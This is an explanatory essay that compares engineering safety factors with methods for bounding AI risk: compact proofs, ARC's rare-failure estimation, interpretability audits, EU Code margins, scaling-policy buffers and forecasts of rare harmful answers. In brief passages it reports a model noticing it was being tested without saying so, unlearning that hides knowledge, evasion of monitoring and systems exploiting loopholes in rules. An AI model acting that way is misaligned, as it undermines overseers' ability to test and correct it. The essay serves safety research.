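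The network has a single attention layer, which works like a weighted vote. Each of the four numbers gets a share of the attention and adds support for possible answers in proportion to its share. The answer with the most support wins. Two facts about the weights explain most of the results:

1. Larger numbers get more attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight in the vote by about 3.4 on average, wherever it stands in the sequence.
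2. Each number mainly supports itself as the answer.

If the input is 50, 49, 20 and 7, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the answer is 50. A harder input is one 50 and three 49s. The 50 has 3.4 times the weight of each 49, so the three 49s together have about 87% of its weight, and the answer is still 50. If the multiplier had been below 3, the three 49s would have outweighed the 50. The explanation therefore covers inputs that nobody has tried and indicates how a similar network could fail.

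The explanation has some gaps. Numbers below about 7 don't always support themselves most strongly, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

The explanation also implies that the order of the numbers should hardly matter. Gross and colleagues tested this by deleting the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

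### Turning the explanation into a guarantee

The network has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the network's accuracy by trying them all. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ possible inputs. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs, which they call compact proofs.

The first shortcut uses inputs that contain at most three different numbers. For any input, there is a set of these simpler inputs that can be made from its numbers while keeping the same largest number and the same last number. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this design is correct on every input in that set, it is also correct on the original. The computer therefore needs to check only the simpler inputs, much as a bridge designer checks a few of the worst arrangements of traffic.

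Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation. One treats all numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes the worst about their effect. Others replace parts of the network with simplified versions, and again assume the worst about whatever the simplification leaves out. The averages for the 151 networks were:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
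| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two parts of the network | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less computation than the first and still gives a useful guarantee. But it allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, about 60 times the measured rate of 0.08%.

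The guarantee was generally tighter for networks that the simplified version matched more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. A compact proof can therefore also test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess explanations obtained by any method, and lists later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the approach.

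Larger networks pose a problem that Gross and colleagues ran into even in this small one. The attention calculation multiplies several tables of weights together. When they simplified each table separately, the parts left over were small, and so was their actual combined effect. But the worst possible combined effect was orders of magnitude larger, and a proof that allowed for it guaranteed almost nothing.

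Suppose each unit in a larger network adds up 10,000 inputs, after multiplying each by 0.01 or −0.01, and the explanation of the network leaves an unexplained error of 0.001 in every input. If the signs of the errors are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel, and the error in the unit's output is typically about 0.001. If they all push the output in the same direction, it is 0.1. A proof that can't rule out the second case has to allow for an error that grows a hundredfold with each layer, to 10 after two layers and 1,000 after three. The typical error after three layers is still about 0.001. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

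The lower-bound theorem also gives a guarantee without a full account of what is happening inside the structure. For example, a gap under a short leg doesn't change the load at which a table with ductile legs collapses. Gross and colleagues had no property like ductility to rely on. An unexplained part of a network can change the answer, so a compact proof has to subtract from its guarantee the most harm that part could do. The load is no harder to guarantee for a table with a thousand ductile legs than for one with four, but a network with more layers has more unexplained parts to allow for.

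### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest that one solution may be to estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is trying to do this for rare failures.

Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, consider a program that classes a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that chance by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ outputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million samples in all.

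The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the same unusual request caused all three, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. So the researchers would have to show from the network's structure that the conditions are unrelated. Neyman and colleagues don't expect people to understand that structure. They imagine that another program would calculate the estimate from a formal explanation, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

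ARC calls estimates of this kind mechanistic. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) says the word has no clear definition, but offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule applies to every part of the network as well as to the whole. ARC plans to record structure as training adds it to the weights, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophe without needing to have seen a catastrophic output, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

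A single unit can show how to get an estimate from the weights. The unit multiplies one input by 0.6 and another by 0.8, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total has the same distribution, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The unit's average output is therefore 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating that average to within about 1% by running the unit on random inputs would take roughly 21,000 runs.

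The advantage is greater for rare outputs. The chance that the output exceeds 5 is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million, which is the failure probability for a reliability index of 5. Sampling would need about 3.5 million runs on average to produce one such case.

In later layers, the totals no longer follow an exact bell curve. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, therefore carries forward numbers that describe the curve's shape and how the units vary together. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The best versions of the method were more accurate than sampling across amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about 10 million, and some matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. In theory, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width, though the method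 works less well as layers are added.

Hilton also tested the method on rare outputs. Using about as much computation as N samples require, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. If N were a million, such an output would have a probability of one in 100 million, and there would be a 99% chance that none of the million samples contained it.

But these networks were untrained, with random weights, so they had no learned structure to discover. Hilton compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, from untrained networks to trained ones, to be much harder. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026), Hilton, Christiano and Wu invited the public to improve on the method for random networks with eight hidden layers, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds.

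Progress on trained networks has been slow, even for tiny ones. Hilton (2026) wrote in *AlgZoo* that the largest network ARC more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, ARC had not fully understood a 432-weight network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling's accuracy on that network with the same amount of computation. The network Gross and colleagues studied was about twenty times larger, but its task was easier, and they didn't explain every part of it. ARC's standard for full understanding is also unusually strict, because the explanation has to leave almost nothing surprising about how well the network performs.

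ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling on the same computing budget, given suitable advice about the network's structure. Showing that a busy AI model meets the usual bridge target would take about 41 billion sampled answers, so an estimate that only matched sampling would not be enough. Neyman and colleagues expect estimates for real trained networks to do much better than sampling.

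ARC also had a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimate would always be strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so the sum of these errors over all n grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimate could always shrink its squared errors fast enough for their sum to be finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents estimates that achieve this for several mathematical problems. Later, in a collaboration with OpenAI, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to one version of the conjecture, which makes the main version very likely false too. ARC confirmed the counterexample with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

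The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small setback for ARC's overall programme. The main loss is practical. If the conjecture had been true, "strictly better than sampling" might have been a precise replacement for the vague word "mechanistic", and AI systems could have searched for estimates that met that standard. ARC spent about a person-year on the problem, which Hilton and colleagues now consider a mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving it.

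Even a perfect estimator would need a description of the inputs the network will receive and a definition of a catastrophe. Winer lists both among the things ARC still lacks. An estimate made for one mix of requests could also be wrong if the mix changed.

### Guarantees about the world

A bridge engineer ultimately cares about whether people get hurt, and proofs about a network's answers stop short of that. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to extend them. It has three components:

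1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world, including what is uncertain.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA. The verifier would have to prove that the risk of harm from a requested sequence was below a stated limit. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related suggestion, to build such machines so that they won't run without a proof of safety. These checks apply to an AI system's output, so they could work even if nobody understood the network that produced it.

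A critic on an AI safety forum objected that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. The critic noted that structural engineers' models estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, and that nobody mistakes these estimates for proofs. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain design errors, but not a broken transistor or a bad landing. By the critic's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

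The critic thought the more serious AI threats would be far harder to model than a landing. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

An advocate of provable safety replied that every branch of engineering has precise models, derived partly from physics and partly from experiments. The models may be inexact, but engineers can calculate exactly with them and prove that the calculated chance of failure is below a limit. Each model rests on a more basic one. Chip designers, for example, treat a memory chip as a store of ones and zeros and rely on a deeper model of its electrical behaviour. Attackers have exploited the gap between the two models by repeatedly reading certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring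 cells flip. The advocate concluded that designers also need proofs at the electrical level. The critic could equally cite the case as an example of a guarantee that failed because of something outside the model.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what a proof is. The lower-bound theorem is proved for an idealised structure, and engineers rely on tests to show that real steel is ductile enough for it to apply. The proof is still valuable because it reduces a question about a whole building to a few properties that engineers can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a limit on risk is also closer to a bridge's target reliability than to a guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong.

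Engineers don't simulate the atoms in a bridge. They need only a few quantities, such as load and yield strength, so the critic's argument from simulation is weaker than it looks. A safety proof for DNA sequences would need similar quantities for harm to people, and the critic is right that biology is very far from supplying them. Better theorem-proving doesn't solve this problem. An AI model could settle ARC's conjecture because the conjecture was purely mathematical, whereas a world model also has to match reality.

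### What researchers can explain in large models

Researchers have no agreed measure of how much of a large language model's behaviour they have explained. One obstacle is that a single unit, or neuron, may seem to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, an arrangement they call superposition. To separate the features, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

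Researchers can test the list by replacing the layer's real activity with the autoencoder's version and measuring how much worse the model gets. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing this at one layer typically made a model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining how features in different layers combine would require replacing several layers at once, which could make the model even worse. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate these autoencoders.

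Some researchers have since returned to studying individual neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons in the early image network were hard to interpret. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in the network's size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, but calls this a working hypothesis.

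Another Goodfire result comes closer to a figure for a whole model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company's researchers removed the weakest 92% of a model's neuron activations and its loss rose by only 2.9%. So the model's performance depends mostly on a small share of its activations at any moment. That leaves less to explain, but it doesn't mean that anyone has explained the remaining 8%.

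A 2.9% increase in loss is also larger than it sounds. In the scaling-law example from the previous section, a network trained with 10,000 units of computing power had a loss of 2.13. A network trained with about a sixth of that computing power would have a loss 2.9% higher.

Knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how neurons work together. Winer argues, for example, that dangerous behaviour comes from the interaction of many parts that are harmless on their own. An engineer who knows the strength of every bar in a truss can use the balance of forces to work out how much the truss will carry, but interpretability researchers have no equally general rule for combining neurons.

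Partial explanations can still be useful. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it answers questions on the subject badly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside models after such training and found that most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They also used individual neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

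Other tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. A close reconstruction means the description preserved much of the information. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had detected that it was in a test but didn't mention this in its output.

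Two leading companies have moved their interpretability teams towards work of this kind. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team's main goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

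One of Lindsey's reasons is urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more of what goes wrong. Anthropic also needs to find the causes of past incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. Another reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

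## Safety margins for AI systems

Nobody can yet calculate from a large model's internals when it will fail. But engineers also add safety margins for what they can't calculate, and researchers, companies and the European Union have all proposed that AI developers do the same.

The bridge hanger's safety factor was meaningful because engineers had a definition of failure (the rod breaking), a common scale for load and strength (kilonewtons), and some knowledge of how much each varies. A safety margin for an AI system needs the same three things.

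### Worst-case error over a list of conditions

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, translated safety factors into the mathematics of trained models. Training normally makes a model's average error, called its risk, as low as possible on examples like those in the training data. Varshney used the symbol θ for whatever developers don't know about the conditions of use, such as how common a disease will be among the patients a model sees. R(h, θ) is the risk of a model h under conditions θ. R*(θ) is the risk of the best model that someone could have chosen if they had known θ in advance. Developers then look for a model that keeps one of these two quantities small:

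- counterpart of a safety factor: the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)
- counterpart of a safety margin: the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) − R*(θ)

Suppose a network looks for cracks in photographs of bridges, and its developers compare it with the best possible model in three conditions:

| Conditions | Network's error | Best possible error | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2% | 1% | 2.0 | 1 point |
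| Wet | 9% | 6% | 1.5 | 3 points |
| Night | 20% | 5% | 4.0 | 15 points |

The maximum ratio is 4.0 and the maximum difference is 15 points, both for photographs taken at night. If nobody had thought to include night photographs, the maximums would have been 2.0 and 3 points, and the formula would not have revealed the omission.

So the result depends on who draws up the list. Varshney and Alemzadeh repeat the formula in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) and suggest some unknowns it can handle, such as mislabelled training examples or uncertainty about how common each category will be. In these cases, developers know what kind of thing they are uncertain about. They also warn that the true distribution may be impossible to know. That is a particular problem for language models, because nobody can describe unfamiliar requests with a measure like the wind speed engineers use for storms.

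Varshney's formula also differs from an engineer's safety factor in that it compares one model's error with another's, rather than a rod's strength with its load. A ratio of 1 means no better model exists, but even the best possible model might be wrong one time in five. A closer counterpart would divide the highest error rate users can tolerate by the worst rate they will encounter. If bridge inspectors could tolerate an error rate of 25% and the rate at night were 20%, the factor at night would be 25/20, or 1.25.

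Someone then has to justify the 25%. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds a threshold, and they note that the usual measures of error are abstract and have no direct link to loss of life. People may also disagree about what counts as an error. In Varshney's example of loan approval, applicants want the loan whether or not they can repay it, lenders want to approve only those who will repay, and society wants protected groups treated fairly.

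For that last case, American guidance on discrimination already has a number, the four-fifths rule, which Varshney and Alemzadeh turn into a limit on harm. If a model's average harm to other people is 4%, its average harm to a protected group may be at most 5/4 of that, or 5%. Both figures use the same scale, so anyone with the data can check the limit. But it restricts only the ratio of harm between groups, so a model that harmed 40% of other people and 50% of the protected group would also pass.

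Another candidate for a margin is the distance between an input and the point where a classifier would change its answer. Models usually report low confidence near that boundary, so developers can have a model pass such cases to a person. Varshney warns that this works only where there was plenty of training data. Elsewhere the boundary is little more than a guess, so an input may be far from it and the model highly confident but wrong. Certified robustness makes the distance exact, but it proves only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

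### The European safety margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly calls for a safety margin. The provision is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow it comply with the AI Act.

Under Measure 4.1, a company first defines tiers of risk for each serious danger, such as help with cyberattacks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and the company's model must not yet have reached at least one of them. When the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of trouble:

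1. The model may become more capable after the assessment.
2. The tests may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
3. People may get round the safeguards or switch them off, or the safeguards may fail in some other way.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to detail the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. Engineers do something similar when they state which loads and failure modes a calculation covers.

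The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". It gives no number for the margin and no method for calculating one, and its glossary doesn't define the term. Companies may also express the risk in words such as "moderate", and nobody can calculate how far "moderate" is from a limit. The Eurocode, by contrast, gives engineers a target and factors for meeting it.

In defence of the Code, the early safety factors for structures were also judgments. Regulators could start the same way, with a crude number that every company had to use and report, and adjust it later.

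The Code's reference to the past accuracy of assessments also suggests how a company might calculate part of the margin. Suppose it tested five earlier models to find the longest task each could complete. Testers with better tools later found that the models could complete tasks 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9 times as long. On average, the original tests underestimated the length of task the models could complete by a factor of about 1.4.

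The Eurocode's rule for product tests, described earlier, could supply a margin for the next model. If the company had five results, did not know the scatter in advance and assumed a lognormal distribution, it would have to treat the new model as able to complete tasks 7.4 times as long as its test indicated. If it already knew the scatter from many comparable models, the factor would fall to 2.8. The calculation would still cover only the second kind of trouble on the Code's list, and it assumes the new model resembles the old ones.

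The public may never see such a calculation. Companies send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summaries must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the Code does not require them to state the margin. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this lack of transparency. It also noted that companies set their own acceptable level of risk, though they must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release. It found that almost no company had defined such a level at that time.

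The Commission was due to start enforcing the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so regulators can now ask companies how they set their margins.

### Buffers in company policies

Some companies included something like a margin in their own policies before the Code existed. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The policy set out safety levels, each with its own protective measures, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the next level's measures in place before its models reached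 that level (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

A fourfold step between tests is an inspection interval, and it creates a margin only if the tests give warning early enough. Inspectors who check a corroding cable every five years must be able to detect corrosion at least five years before the cable becomes dangerous. Similarly, Anthropic's tests would have to give warning at least one fourfold increase before the dangerous level.

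Testing in small steps doesn't reveal the level at which a system becomes dangerous. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes gives the example of physicists who worry that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a weapon with a tenth of the planned yield, and then one with two tenths, would not help them, because each success shows only that that particular weapon was safe. An engineer who adds weight to a bridge in stages has the same problem, but can also measure how far the bridge bends and compare the result with a calculation.

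The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold step but allowed six months for gains from fine-tuning. In its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) records that OpenAI, Meta and xAI also had frameworks by late 2025.

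Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect that July. Its recommendations for the industry replace safety levels with a requirement that developers whose models reach a dangerous capability should make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. The table of thresholds has no numerical buffer, though Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

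Competition was another reason for the change. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Outside pressure has changed safety factors before, as when Britain cut its factors for steel bars during the wartime shortage. But those engineers had experience with many similar structures, while an AI company may face a capability that no earlier model had.

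A strong argument may well be safer than an arbitrary number, since it can include facts that no single measurement captures. But it is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The new policy also introduced regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic describes as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. If the company later compared those estimates with what happened, it would learn something about how much their errors vary.

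### How long a fourfold buffer lasts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mainly on software tasks.

Suppose a company decides that a model able to complete 40-hour tasks would be dangerous without new safeguards. Its best model can complete 10-hour tasks, so it has a fourfold buffer. Fourfold growth is two doublings, which take 7.2 months at 3.6 months each.

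The example rests on several assumptions:

- The doubling time stays at 3.6 months, and the company's own models keep up with the trend.
- The danger depends on task length, and the 40-hour figure is right.
- The test measures the model's full ability. If the model could really complete 20-hour tasks, only one doubling would remain, and the buffer would last 3.6 months.
- Progress is smooth. In practice, a single new model might use up most of the buffer at once.

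The figure applies to a company's successive models. Each model's weights stay fixed after release, but better tools and prompts can still make it more capable.

Effective compute gives a similar answer. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress by supposing that effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold increase would take about 7.6 months. Doubling the rate would raise growth to 81-fold a year and shorten that time to 3.8 months.

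If the loads on a bridge grew by 2% a year, they would use up a fourfold safety factor in 70 years, so bridge engineers can set a factor once and check it occasionally. The European Code requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. At METR's rate, task length grows 3.2-fold in that time, which would reduce a fourfold buffer to about 1.3.

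AI companies might do better to base the buffer on how long they need to prepare. If a new safeguard takes a year to develop and test, the buffer has to last a year, which requires a factor of about 10 at METR's rate.

### Forecasting rare answers

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would behave in widespread use from a much smaller test. A company might test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to people who ask billions.

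The method first assigns each question a probability that the model will give a particular harmful answer, rather than a pass or a fail. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the probability of a specific answer even if the model never produces it. For broader kinds of behaviour, they can estimate the probability by asking the same question many times. The probability is more informative than a pass, just as a broken steel sample is more informative than one that held.

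Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of questions rises in a regular way as the set grows. If p is that highest probability, the logarithm of 1/p shrinks by a constant ratio with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. In the following invented example, the logarithm (to base 10) falls by a third each time, from 9 to 6 to 4 and so on:

| Number of questions | Highest chance of the harmful answer |
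|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A set of a million questions would probably include one that produced the harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts. Someone who asked only the first 1,000 questions, once each, would almost certainly see no harmful answer and might conclude that the model was safe.

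The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the researchers had tested. They covered behaviour such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and most forecasts of the worst question's risk were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That accuracy would be poor for a beam's bending strength, but it is useful for a danger that ordinary testing would miss.

The mathematics comes from the same theory of extremes that engineers use to estimate the worst wind from a short record, and it leads to the same Gumbel curve. Engineers who estimate the 1,000-year wind from a 30-year record are extending the record by a factor of only about 33, but they can't wait 1,000 years to check the estimate. AI researchers can check their forecasts by running the extra questions. After enough forecasts, they would know how large the errors tend to be, and a margin has to be based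 on that scatter. If forecasts were rarely too low by more than a factor of ten, for example, a cautious company could multiply each one by ten before deciding whether to release a model.

Unlike ARC's attempts to estimate rare outputs, the method doesn't require understanding the model's internals. But it doesn't cover distribution shift, because the test questions have to come from the same source as the questions people will ask. Researchers also have to name the harmful behaviour before they can calculate its probability.

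### A limit based on predicting text

The buffers above assume that someone can measure how capable a model is. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare their models' capability by how well the models predict text (Pachocki, 2026). This measure, perplexity, is another way of stating the loss described earlier.

Companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI did publish scores for its own models for the first time, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam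 Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity has advantages as a scale because it is a single number that keeps changing as models improve, whereas models eventually reach the top score on most benchmarks. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would not reflect.

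Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised OpenAI for sharing its data, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, can make it far more capable without changing its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

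Second, a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still do badly at predicting ordinary text.

Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also suggested tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

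Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems, including progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even for OpenAI's own models, the graph may not fully account for a change in how they divide text into tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

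Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the capability of the best models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, the limit could roughly halve the speed of progress. The fourfold buffer that lasted 7 months would then last about 14, if growth in task length slowed by the same proportion. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially if a limit led companies to focus entirely on other methods.

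So a limit on perplexity might gain time, and Larsen and colleagues conclude that it would do some good, though less than other proposals for slowing down. The more serious problem with basing a safety margin on it is that nobody can express the quality of monitoring in units of perplexity, so nobody knows how good monitoring has to be for a model with a score of 0.75. Highway engineers can raise a bridge's weight limit after strengthening it because they measure both the traffic and the bridge's strength in kilonewtons.

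Researchers also cannot say in advance which abilities will appear at a given score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted where each capability would appear on OpenAI's graph. On OpenAI's scale, the model behind the first ChatGPT and one that helps solve open problems in mathematics differ by only about a fifth of the original score.

### Writing down what counts as failure

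Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineers. The next year, he called for hundreds of pages of documentation listing, for each kind of use, how a system should behave and how large an error was acceptable. Such documentation would define failure, which is necessary for setting a safety margin.

Byrnes wrote his post partly as a reply. He used to work at an engineering firm, where his colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do. A sensor, for example, might have to report a quantity every few milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise. Similarly, a bridge must not fall, or sway more than a stated distance under a given wind and traffic. But companies hope to build AI that can do what Jeff Bezos did at Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have written a specification for running a cloud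 computing business, because none existed yet. An AI system that invented such businesses would be valuable because nobody could tell it in advance what to do.

One possible answer is to specify only what the system must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a capable system pursuing a goal would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. If developers could rely on the system to follow the spirit of the list, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as a 300-page list. Either way, developers wouldn't know how to ensure, with an engineer's level of confidence, that the system obeys.

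The loophole argument is mainly about systems that search for ways around their rules. A list of forbidden outcomes is more promising for preventing accidents. Bridge specifications also consist largely of outcomes to avoid, rather than descriptions of everything a bridge will do. A commenter on Byrnes's post recommended a method from industrial safety: naming the unwanted outcomes, then the conditions that make them possible. For example, if a device must not be struck by lightning, its designers should count being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a failure in itself.

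Another commenter noted that AI companies already do a lot of what Achiam wanted. Much of their safety work on current chatbots is writing long specifications for situations such as requests for medical advice or biological weapons. The European Code also asks companies to describe the principles a model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse to discuss.

These documents describe what a model should do, but the Code doesn't require companies to specify how large an error is acceptable, which is the other half of Achiam's proposal. Companies could do this for narrow tasks. A model that copies dosages from prescriptions into a database has failed if one digit is wrong, and a hospital could decide how often it will accept that. If a model advises a patient on whether to have an operation, doctors might disagree about which answers were failures. Byrnes's objection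 gets stronger as the work becomes more open-ended, and companies have strong financial reasons to give models more open-ended work.

Byrnes still agrees with Achiam that engineering practices of this kind will be essential before AI systems run large parts of the world. But he thinks any specification would have to describe a system's motives or disposition rather than its individual actions, and he doesn't know what such a specification would look like.

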